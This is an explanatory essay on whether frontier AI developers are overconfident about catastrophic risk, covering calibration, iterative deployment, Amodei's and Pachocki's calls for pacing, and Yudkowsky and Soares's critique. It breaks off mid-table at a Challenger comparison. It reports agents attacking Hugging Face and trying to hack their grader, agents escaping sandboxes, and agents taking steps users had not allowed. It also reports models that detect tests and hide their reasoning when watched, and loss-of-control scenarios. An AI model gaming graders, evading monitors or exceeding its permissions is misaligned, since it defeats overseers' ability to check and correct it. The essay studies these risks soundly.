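# Are frontier AI developers overconfident about managing catastrophic risk from their own systems?

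## What it would mean for an AI developer to be overconfident

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People who run these companies have said for years that the technology could end in catastrophe. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have kept building more capable systems since, and observers disagree about why. One possible explanation is that the developers are overconfident, meaning they believe they control the danger better than they do.

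Developers often warn about their technology and commit to building it in the same text. On 30 November 2026 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. When Anthropic registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He added that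 he strongly believed a good outcome was possible, though probably not on the industry's "default path".

People who estimate these risks have different harms in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. The argument about overconfidence mostly concerns malicious use and one kind of malfunction, loss of control. Malicious use means that a person uses the system to commit a crime, and the worst cases are biological weapons and large cyberattacks. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7, 2026) gives the extreme example of a disease that kills most of the world's population. Loss of control means that the AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop it. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to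 Sam Altman*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI systems could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but it is far from extinction, so one speaker's figure for "catastrophe" isn't directly comparable with another's for "extinction".

A few terms help explain where a developer's control could fail. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing it, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers do part of this through reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates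 what the developer wants, so a system can learn to earn it in ways nobody intended. One way to catch this is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a system writes before it acts. This works only to the extent that the written reasoning matches what drives the behaviour.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" to mean more confidence than the facts warrant, which is narrower than the everyday sense of boldness. A surgeon who is sure of her skill is not overconfident if her results justify it. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using the word for three different errors.

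About 64% of the studies they counted dealt with overestimation, which means rating one's own ability, performance, level of control or chance of success too highly. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. An AI developer would make this error if it believed that its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing, would hold an agent that could get out, or that its monitors caught nine in ten harmful actions when they caught five in ten.

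Overplacement is the mistaken belief that one is better than others. A developer might believe it should build the most capable systems first because it is more careful than its rivals. It may be right, but at most two of five developers can be safer than the group's median, so if three or more believe they are, at least one is wrong.

The remaining error, overprecision, is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. Researchers typically ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. A developer would be overprecise if it put the chance of an agent escaping at between 1% and 2% when its evidence fitted anything from 0.1% to 20%. People can be overprecise whether they think a risk is high or low, so a critic who is certain of disaster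 can make this error just as easily.

Moore and Healy's more surprising finding is that overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. They explain this by noting that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose someone expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, finds it hard and scores two. She is unsure how she did, so she sensibly guesses three, which is closer to what she expected. She knows even less about how everyone else did, so she guesses four for them. If the others also scored two, she has overestimated her own score and rated herself below people who did no better. On an easy quiz, both errors reverse. These errors follow from Bayes' law, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and don't require vanity.

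Controlling an AI system more capable than its makers looks hard. If the quiz results carry over, developers would tend to overestimate their control and, if anything, be too modest about how they compare with rivals. Research on the illusion of control, which Moore and Healy review, also suggests that developers would overestimate their control, since people do so most when they have little of it. There is considerable doubt that the quiz results carry over, though, because the people in the experiments had just taken the quiz, whereas nobody has yet controlled such a system. The same review finds that people overestimate rare dangers, such as injury in a terrorist attack. So if the true risk from AI is tiny, a leader who warns of it may be exaggerating.

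Evidence for one form of overconfidence doesn't establish another. Collins points out in *Overconfidence* that most people think they drive better than average, but that this isn't evidence that an executive overestimated the prospects of a disastrous merger. He also notes that people who blame a failure on overconfidence have rarely measured the confidence beforehand. Similarly, a failed safeguard at an AI company shows overconfidence only if someone had rated it more highly than it deserved.

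### Four explanations of the same conduct

Suppose a planned system has a true 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (the number is invented). One developer believes the chance is 1% and builds it. Another believes it is 10% and builds it anyway, because it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. The two look alike from outside, but only the first is overconfident. Prims and Moore (2017) make the same distinction in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*. Young people seem to make riskier choices than older people, but this may be because they are more tolerant of risk, not because they are more overconfident.

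A leader might also judge the danger correctly but expect to escape it personally, through money, distance or a well-stocked shelter. This explanation works only if the harm is one that some people can escape. Some people might escape an engineered disease, but they probably couldn't escape an AI system that had taken permanent control of the world.

Or the developer might be right that going ahead is safe enough, either because the risk is small to begin with or because good safeguards make it so. Amodei (2026) takes the second view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that getting them that low would take many years of slowdown, and so probably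 an agreement with China. If Lifland is right about the time needed, Amodei is overestimating his industry's control in Moore and Healy's sense, but if Amodei is right, the risk is manageable, as he says. Nobody has settled this engineering question.

Each explanation leads one to expect somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | What leaders would say | What their safeguards would look like | What they would ask of lawmakers |
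|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Sincere assurances about particular safeguards, and surprise when one fails | Real spending, sized to an estimate that is too low; more failures than the developer forecast | Light rules, since stricter ones seem needless |
| Knowing acceptance | Open talk of a high risk, with a reason that outweighs it | Gaps the developer knows about; less caution when a rival gains ground | Rules that bind all competitors at once, if rivalry is the real reason; few rules, if profit is |
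| Expected personal escape | Talk of danger to the public, little about danger to themselves | Private protection ahead of public protection | Little effort on the public's behalf; perhaps shields against liability |
| Correct judgement | A low estimate, with evidence that outsiders can check | Failures about as rare as the developer forecast | Openness to inspection; opposition to rules that cost more than they protect |

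Developers' words are the weakest of these clues because they take little effort to produce. A company that sells shares in the United States has to disclose what could hurt its investors, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out, so such filings normally list many dangers. Anthropic's list was still long, filling 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Yet Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and mentioned extinction only briefly. Other critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by how frightening they are, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports. An executive who openly names a high risk has not overlooked it, but he could still misjudge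 the particular safeguard he is relying on.

A developer's requests to lawmakers can be hard to interpret because developers with different motives and beliefs might ask for the same thing. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. That request might come from a developer that goes ahead only because its rivals would, one that is sure its own systems would pass, or one that wants to burden its competitors. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected the proposal to prompt accusations of the last motive. The interpretation also depends on when the request was made. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* found an earlier essay of his inconsistent because he expected "powerful AI" within one or two years but still wanted transparency rules first and binding ones later. Judged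 on that essay alone, his requests would look much more like misjudgement than they did after June.

Safeguards are better evidence of how a developer views risk, partly because adopting them means giving something up. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks, though he said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is hard to reconcile with a belief that the danger is negligible, but it is about equally consistent with thinking the risk is manageable and with accepting a good deal of it.

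The clearest test of whether a developer has misjudged a risk or knowingly accepted it is how it would act if it learned that the risk was higher than it thought. Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken at face value, this means Anthropic's conduct depends on a belief that could be mistaken. But in the same sentence he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the kind of reason people give for accepting a risk they have seen clearly. Both explanations can also be true of the same developer. A leader may misjudge the cyber risk and knowingly accept the biological one, and people within a company may disagree.

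### Which claims anyone can score

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, she is well calibrated. Checking this requires a fair number of forecasts with known outcomes.

A track record can't show that a leader's estimate of the risk of human extinction is miscalibrated, because the estimate concerns a single event. If that event happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Survival would be weak evidence, since it would favour a person who put the risk at 1% over one who put it at 10% by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. ABC7's story says "no one knows" how reasonable the fears of a cataclysm are. People can still argue about the reasons behind a leader's estimate.

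Claims about safeguards are different, because developers make many of them and soon learn whether they were right. In a test, for example, an agent either stays inside the sandbox or gets out, as agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic did in incidents the companies disclosed in July 2026.

Here is how such a claim could be scored, again with invented numbers. A developer runs ten independent test setups and rates each of them 99% secure. Two fail. If the rating were right, the chances would be:

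- no failures: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.9044
- exactly one failure: 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.0914
- two or more failures: 1 − 0.9044 − 0.0914 ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4%

Two failures would therefore be very unlikely if the developer's figures were right. If each setup were only 90% secure, the chance of two or more failures would be about 26%, roughly sixty times higher. The failures are strong evidence that 99% was too high, but they don't mean that the developer has a 0.4% chance of being right, since that also depends on how believable the rating was beforehand.

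The calculation assumes that the setups fail independently. If all ten run on the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that opens every one of them, the chance of two or more failures is 1%, more than double the chance for independent setups. The result also depends on the number of setups. A developer that ran 200 independent setups, each with a 99% chance of holding, should expect two failures and would see at least two about 60% of the time. Someone who reads about two escapes in the news can't tell whether the developer was overconfident without knowing how many setups held.

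Even a clean test of this kind wouldn't show which error the developer had made. Moore and Healy point out that when people rate their confidence in one item at a time, overestimation and overprecision become the same thing. A developer that is too sure a setup will hold is both overrating its control and being too certain. They prefer to ask about a whole set of items. The developer would then forecast how many of the ten setups will fail, with a range around the number. If it had forecast "one, possibly as many as four," two failures would have been close to its estimate and within its range.

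Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An agent that recognises a test may not try to escape its sandbox. A developer that counts each run without an escape as a success will then overestimate how secure the sandbox is, even if its calculations are honest.

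## The developers' case that the risk can be managed step by step

Developers argue that they can manage the risk by building AI in steps. They build a system somewhat more capable than the last, find out what is wrong with it while the damage is still small, fix what they find, and then build the next one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment when the steps are public releases. Developers rarely make the stronger claim that they could design a safe AI system from theory and get it right the first time.

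Managing the risk step by step can work only if dangerous faults appear in weaker systems before they appear in stronger ones. Real use also has to expose problems that nobody predicted, and developers have to improve their safeguards before taking the next step. Because several companies are building these systems at once, the careful ones have to persuade the others to take similar precautions.

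The best recent evidence that faults show up early is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. If he is right, the industry learned about a dangerous fault before it did serious harm, as developers hope to do.

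Developers can also learn little from a system that is too weak, as Amodei acknowledges. He thinks the calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. So developers learn from a weaker system only if it is similar enough to the next one to share its faults, and it is hard to know beforehand how similar it needs to be. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls the company's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise it.

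### How OpenAI came to release in steps

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in stages in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had found the model useful but feared people would use it to write phishing emails. It published versions of the model gradually and looked for abuse after each stage. It saw no significant misuse, so it published the full weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model.

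OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers in 2020 and sold access to it, partly because a company can't take back weights once it has published them. OpenAI said it could not easily predict how people would use the model and wanted to be able to respond if they misused it. It also wanted the income, partly to pay for safety work. The same arrangement later helped OpenAI and Microsoft find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo.

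Those lessons were about what people did with the models, but more recently OpenAI has also had to correct what the models do unasked. In July 2026 it described agents that sometimes took steps the user had not allowed. Its staff turned the failures they had seen into tests, found that the models were bad at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do better. They also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the session and alert the user. By OpenAI's own account, doing better on the tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Forgetting an instruction halfway through a long task is the sort of fault that people notice more easily than they predict.

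OpenAI set a limit on this method in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). It said that AI of roughly the current level should spread everywhere, and that society tends to adapt to the technology as it develops. But it called the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, potentially catastrophic, and said that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to align and control it. Developers would therefore need safeguards before release, and couldn't rely on the release to reveal that they were missing. OpenAI added that empirical safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down.

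This limit covers deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while they were being tested. A system can do damage while its developer is still learning what it does. By the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how fast to build systems as well as how to release them.

### Whether safeguards can keep up

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a good argument that companies should adopt rough safety rules now, notice where they fail and revise them, much as they do with products, rather than wait until safeguards are mature. Industries such as nuclear power carry out regular, extensive risk assessments, but Karnofsky thinks AI researchers could easily need decades to reach a comparable understanding. He accepts that companies will often justify the early rules poorly, but suggests that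 critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it eventually settles the questions it left open.

This is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show that the repairs will come faster than the dangers, and Pachocki isn't sure they will. He reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main way of checking, is becoming less reliable.

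The method depends on OpenAI not scoring a model's written reasoning during training. If it did, the model could score better by writing innocent-looking reasoning, regardless of what it then did. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other models, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI may therefore be making its models behave better while losing the ability to confirm it.

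Outside critics think this has already happened. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test further, and it may have had other grounds for confidence. If it didn't, it took the next step before it had the results of the last one.

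### The race to the top

One company's caution does little good if another is careless. Suppose five developers each build a powerful system. Four of the systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the fifth has a 20% chance (the numbers are invented, and the chances are independent). The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

- as things stand: 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.80 ≈ 23%
- if one of the careful developers cuts its own risk to 0.1%: 1 − 0.99^3 × 0.999 × 0.80 ≈ 22%
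- if the careless developer comes down to 1%: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

A careful company therefore does the most good by changing what the careless one does. Anthropic plans to do this through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

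Developers do seem to copy each other. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), Altman promised the same for OpenAI, though that promise didn't require OpenAI to hold back a model. But Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

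Amodei also admits that while the leading company has the most influence on the others, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers its "top" badly inadequate. Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. This is hard to settle from the record, since nobody can observe how fast or how careful the industry would have been without Anthropic.

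These measures help only if better practice reduces the danger, which is why Amodei insists in his November essay that AI isn't a roll of the dice. He argues that the risk of a criminal using a model to build a weapon depends on the safeguards and how well the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He adds that carefully built AI is among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

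This seems right, but it doesn't follow that good choices can make the risk very small. A climber's choices make a large difference to her chances on K2, but the mountain is still dangerous for the best climbers. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the stronger claim without arguing for it. But Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects, so the two mostly disagree about systems that nobody has built yet.

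### What changed Amodei's mind

In January 2026 Amodei was worried but was not asking anyone to slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reported that he expected AI to be "better than humans at essentially everything" soon and thought disaster was plausible but not inevitable. He wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he was optimistic, provided AI leaders and governments were candid and took the threats more seriously. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, interpreted him as committing to the race because others would go ahead regardless.

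By September Amodei thought the industry had to slow down, and he gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, leaves less time to fix problems in one system before the next is built. Second, he cited the attack on Hugging Face, and warned against treating it as one company's failure because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

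He also believes that developers can now make good use of extra time, which he thinks they couldn't in 2023. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability. They would spend the time on alignment, testing, better day-to-day operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

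By "pacing" he doesn't mean halting training, and in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep advanced chips from China while democracies slow down, so that authoritarian states don't get ahead. He also sees a downside to delay, since he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

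Some politicians think Anthropic's CEO is asking for far too little. After he outlined possible legislation in November, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki had reached a similar position by September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he said this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

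In November he suggested how developers might agree on when to slow down, using a measure called perplexity. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text kept out of its training. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

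OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores for several models on the company's own computer code. The perplexities below are conversions that assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
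| 0.68 to 0.70 (still to come) | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then move to the next limit, with a new milestone. This would make the step-by-step approach considerably stricter, because developers would agree beforehand on the condition for continuing. At present each company decides for itself whether it has fixed enough to continue, usually with a rival close behind. But Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

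Pachocki lists several serious weaknesses of perplexity as a measure of danger. Reasoning in writing before answering lets a model do far more but doesn't change its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although OpenAI's models had improved a great deal in between. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

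The scores are also hard to compare between companies that use different test data or split text into tokens differently. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure, 0.819, only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and Microsoft's model splits text the same way. No text is perfectly predictable, so perplexity has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, small improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains.

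Even with a perfect version of the measure, developers couldn't tell what a model will be able to do at a given score. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is a problem for the step-by-step approach, since developers can't easily prepare a safeguard against an ability they don't expect.

OpenAI and Anthropic also explain the recent speed-up differently. Amodei attributes it mainly to AI helping to build AI. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. They describe different measures, so both could be right. But if OpenAI's explanation holds more generally, restricting recursive self-improvement would slow progress less than Amodei's account suggests.

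### Where the other developers stand

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI both expressed support for Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk replied "Dario is right" without mentioning any policy.

Meta has published the weights of many of its models. The step-by-step argument is harder to apply to these models, because the company can't withdraw them if someone finds a fault.

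Staff at these companies seem to agree more than their leaders do. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees, from every US frontier AI company, signed a letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

### Does calling for a slowdown count against overconfidence?

One answer is that it does. A developer that was sure of its safeguards would have little reason to ask for more time. Amodei changed his position within months of the events he cites, and OpenAI published scores that let competitors see more clearly where it stands. The call wasn't much of a reversal for OpenAI, which had said a year earlier that research might show the field should slow down. The step-by-step approach requires developers to be willing to slow down when a step goes badly.

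The other answer is that people who say they need more caution than they thought are admitting that they once underestimated the need for it. In January Amodei already believed that powerful AI was a year or two away. Such AI could presumably help build its successors, so it is a little odd that this prospect changed his mind by September. The companies' conduct is also mixed. On the day OpenAI published Pachocki's warning about speed, it announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", though Amodei later announced the six-week delay.

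Well-calibrated people often change their minds, so doing so isn't by itself evidence of overconfidence. But their changes should roughly cancel out in the long run, because anyone who expects new evidence to leave them more worried on average should already be more worried. A long series of revisions towards greater danger would therefore suggest that developers started out too confident.

Most of the 2026 revisions do go that way. Amodei now wants slower progress, and Pachocki trusts chain-of-thought monitoring less. OpenAI has also backed away from its goal of fully autonomous AI research by March 2028 and now talks of people and machines working in "tandem", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. But these three changes come from two companies in a single year and probably share causes, so they are closer to one revision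 than to three.

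## The case that developers overrate their control

Some critics accept that developers learn from every system they build, but still expect them to lose control eventually. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. On the book's website, in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that they don't think any team using modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, even the most careful developer overestimates its control when it relies on its own care.

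### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system that could overpower its makers differs from every system they tested before it, because none of those could. This is true by definition. How much the difference affects the safeguards is an empirical question.
2. If the safeguards fail on such a system, nobody gets a second try. This holds if the system then acts against people and wins, and whether it would do so is also empirical.
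3. Developers' current methods don't give them enough understanding to succeed on the first try. This is an empirical claim about the state of engineering, so better methods could make it false.
4. Success with weaker systems therefore makes developers more confident than they should be. This is the conclusion, and it is only as strong as the empirical claims behind it.

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". To succeed on that try, developers would need safeguards that still work when the system meets conditions unlike those in its training. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, a short restatement of his argument, calls this change a "big distributional shift". A model that behaved well while it had no chance of seizing power would have to keep behaving well once it had one.

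Building in small steps doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a developer trains a series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last, and the fourteenth is the first that could defeat the developer. By then the developer has learned from thirteen systems, but it has never seen how a system behaves when it could win. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes this as the gap between failures that people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer".

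Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky often slides between claiming that developers learn nothing from weaker systems and making the more modest claim that they must get the critical try right. In a discussion of the complaint under Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, his defenders answer that the question was always whether developers learn enough. One of them compares the objection to telling someone worried about the rent that selling paintings brings in money. This makes the disagreement one of degree, and another participant points out that the post gives no way to work out how much of the learning carries over.

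In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as a hopeful example of something that worked the first time. He notes that people generally manage this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real thing. Such practice may be less reliable for AI, because some models can tell a test from real use and could behave differently in each.

Developers largely concede that they don't understand their models well yet, which is partly why Amodei wants an extra year or two for research. One comment in the *Irretrievability* discussion contrasts this with Chernobyl, where engineers at least had a written theory of why the reactor shouldn't explode. Another adds that at least two people had calculated how it could explode under the conditions in which it eventually did. The manuals prohibited those conditions, but the control system didn't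 display the value operators needed to avoid them. If that account is accurate, even people who understand a danger can lose control of it.

Like Amodei, some people who share Yudkowsky's worry hope interpretability will help. One participant writes that it could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one, because developers would catch the model going wrong in time.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to distrust success in alignment tests. Even in simplified models where researchers can enforce strong guarantees about a system's goals, catastrophic outcomes remain possible under a wide class of tests. But the paper shows only that goals with catastrophic outcomes can pass these tests, not that training is likely to produce such goals. Assuming that training favours simple goals isn't enough by itself to estimate the likelihood, because a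 goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability as large or as small as one likes. So developers shouldn't treat a passed test as proof of safety, but they can't use this result to estimate their chance of failure.

Lawfare's review concludes that the book's thesis remains unproven and depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also objects that the book offers little evidence. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force, because if success with weaker systems counts for very little, it is hard to see what a developer could show in advance that would change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. But a developer's claim that its safeguards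 will hold on the first dangerous system has the same problem, since nobody has tested that claim either.

### Whether careful work is enough

In December 2026 Mowshowitz named Amodei's position the "operational excellence theory of alignment", the belief that developers can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by doing their work very well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz agrees that bad work would make the risk much worse, but he doubts that good work is sufficient. In *Pick Your Poison*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed why moderate caution may not be enough.

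Developers can fail by carrying out a safety procedure badly or by not knowing which procedure would work. A hospital pharmacy that measures every dose perfectly can still poison its patients if nobody knows the right dose. Similarly, training a model carefully reduces the risk only to the extent that someone knows what careful training requires for a system smarter than its trainers.

Mowshowitz also says that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else could justify Anthropic's "race to the top". This gives Amodei a motive for believing the theory, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false. He may equally have chosen the "race to the top" because he already believed the theory.

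A better objection is that Amodei doesn't look far enough ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this criticism of Amodei's January essay, and Mowshowitz endorsed it in his own response. They argue that the essay deals only with AI at about the level of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops there. A safeguard that works at that level might fail soon afterwards, especially if the AIs spend their time building better AI.

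Amodei replies that critics of this kind are too sure of themselves. He wrote in the January essay that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, and that some or all of the risks might not materialise. He also criticised "doomerism", meaning treating disaster as inevitable, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Mowshowitz agrees that progress might be slower, but thinks the dangers will certainly be there once AI is advanced enough. He considers the word "doomerism" a way to dismiss people without answering their arguments. Amodei's uncertainty is reasonable, but it applies to his own remedy too. If nobody can predict how dangerous these systems will be, it is hard to be confident that the right choices would make the danger very small.

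Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI companies aren't doing excellent work, and that reckless companies can still be competent enough to matter. They cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw they knew about in the 737 MAX before crashes killed 346 people. Both are still very large companies. Yudkowsky and Soares chose these cases because they went wrong, so the cases don't show how common corner-cutting is, but they do show that competition doesn't reliably eliminate it.

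They also say that observers grade Anthropic "on a curve", praising it for being better than its rivals even though its plans are vague and poorly thought through. Amodei, who defends Anthropic's record, admits to many mistakes. Mowshowitz says the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

### The Challenger estimates

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make companies and governments complacent. Something like this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers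 put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The estimates for the main engines alone varied at least as widely:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
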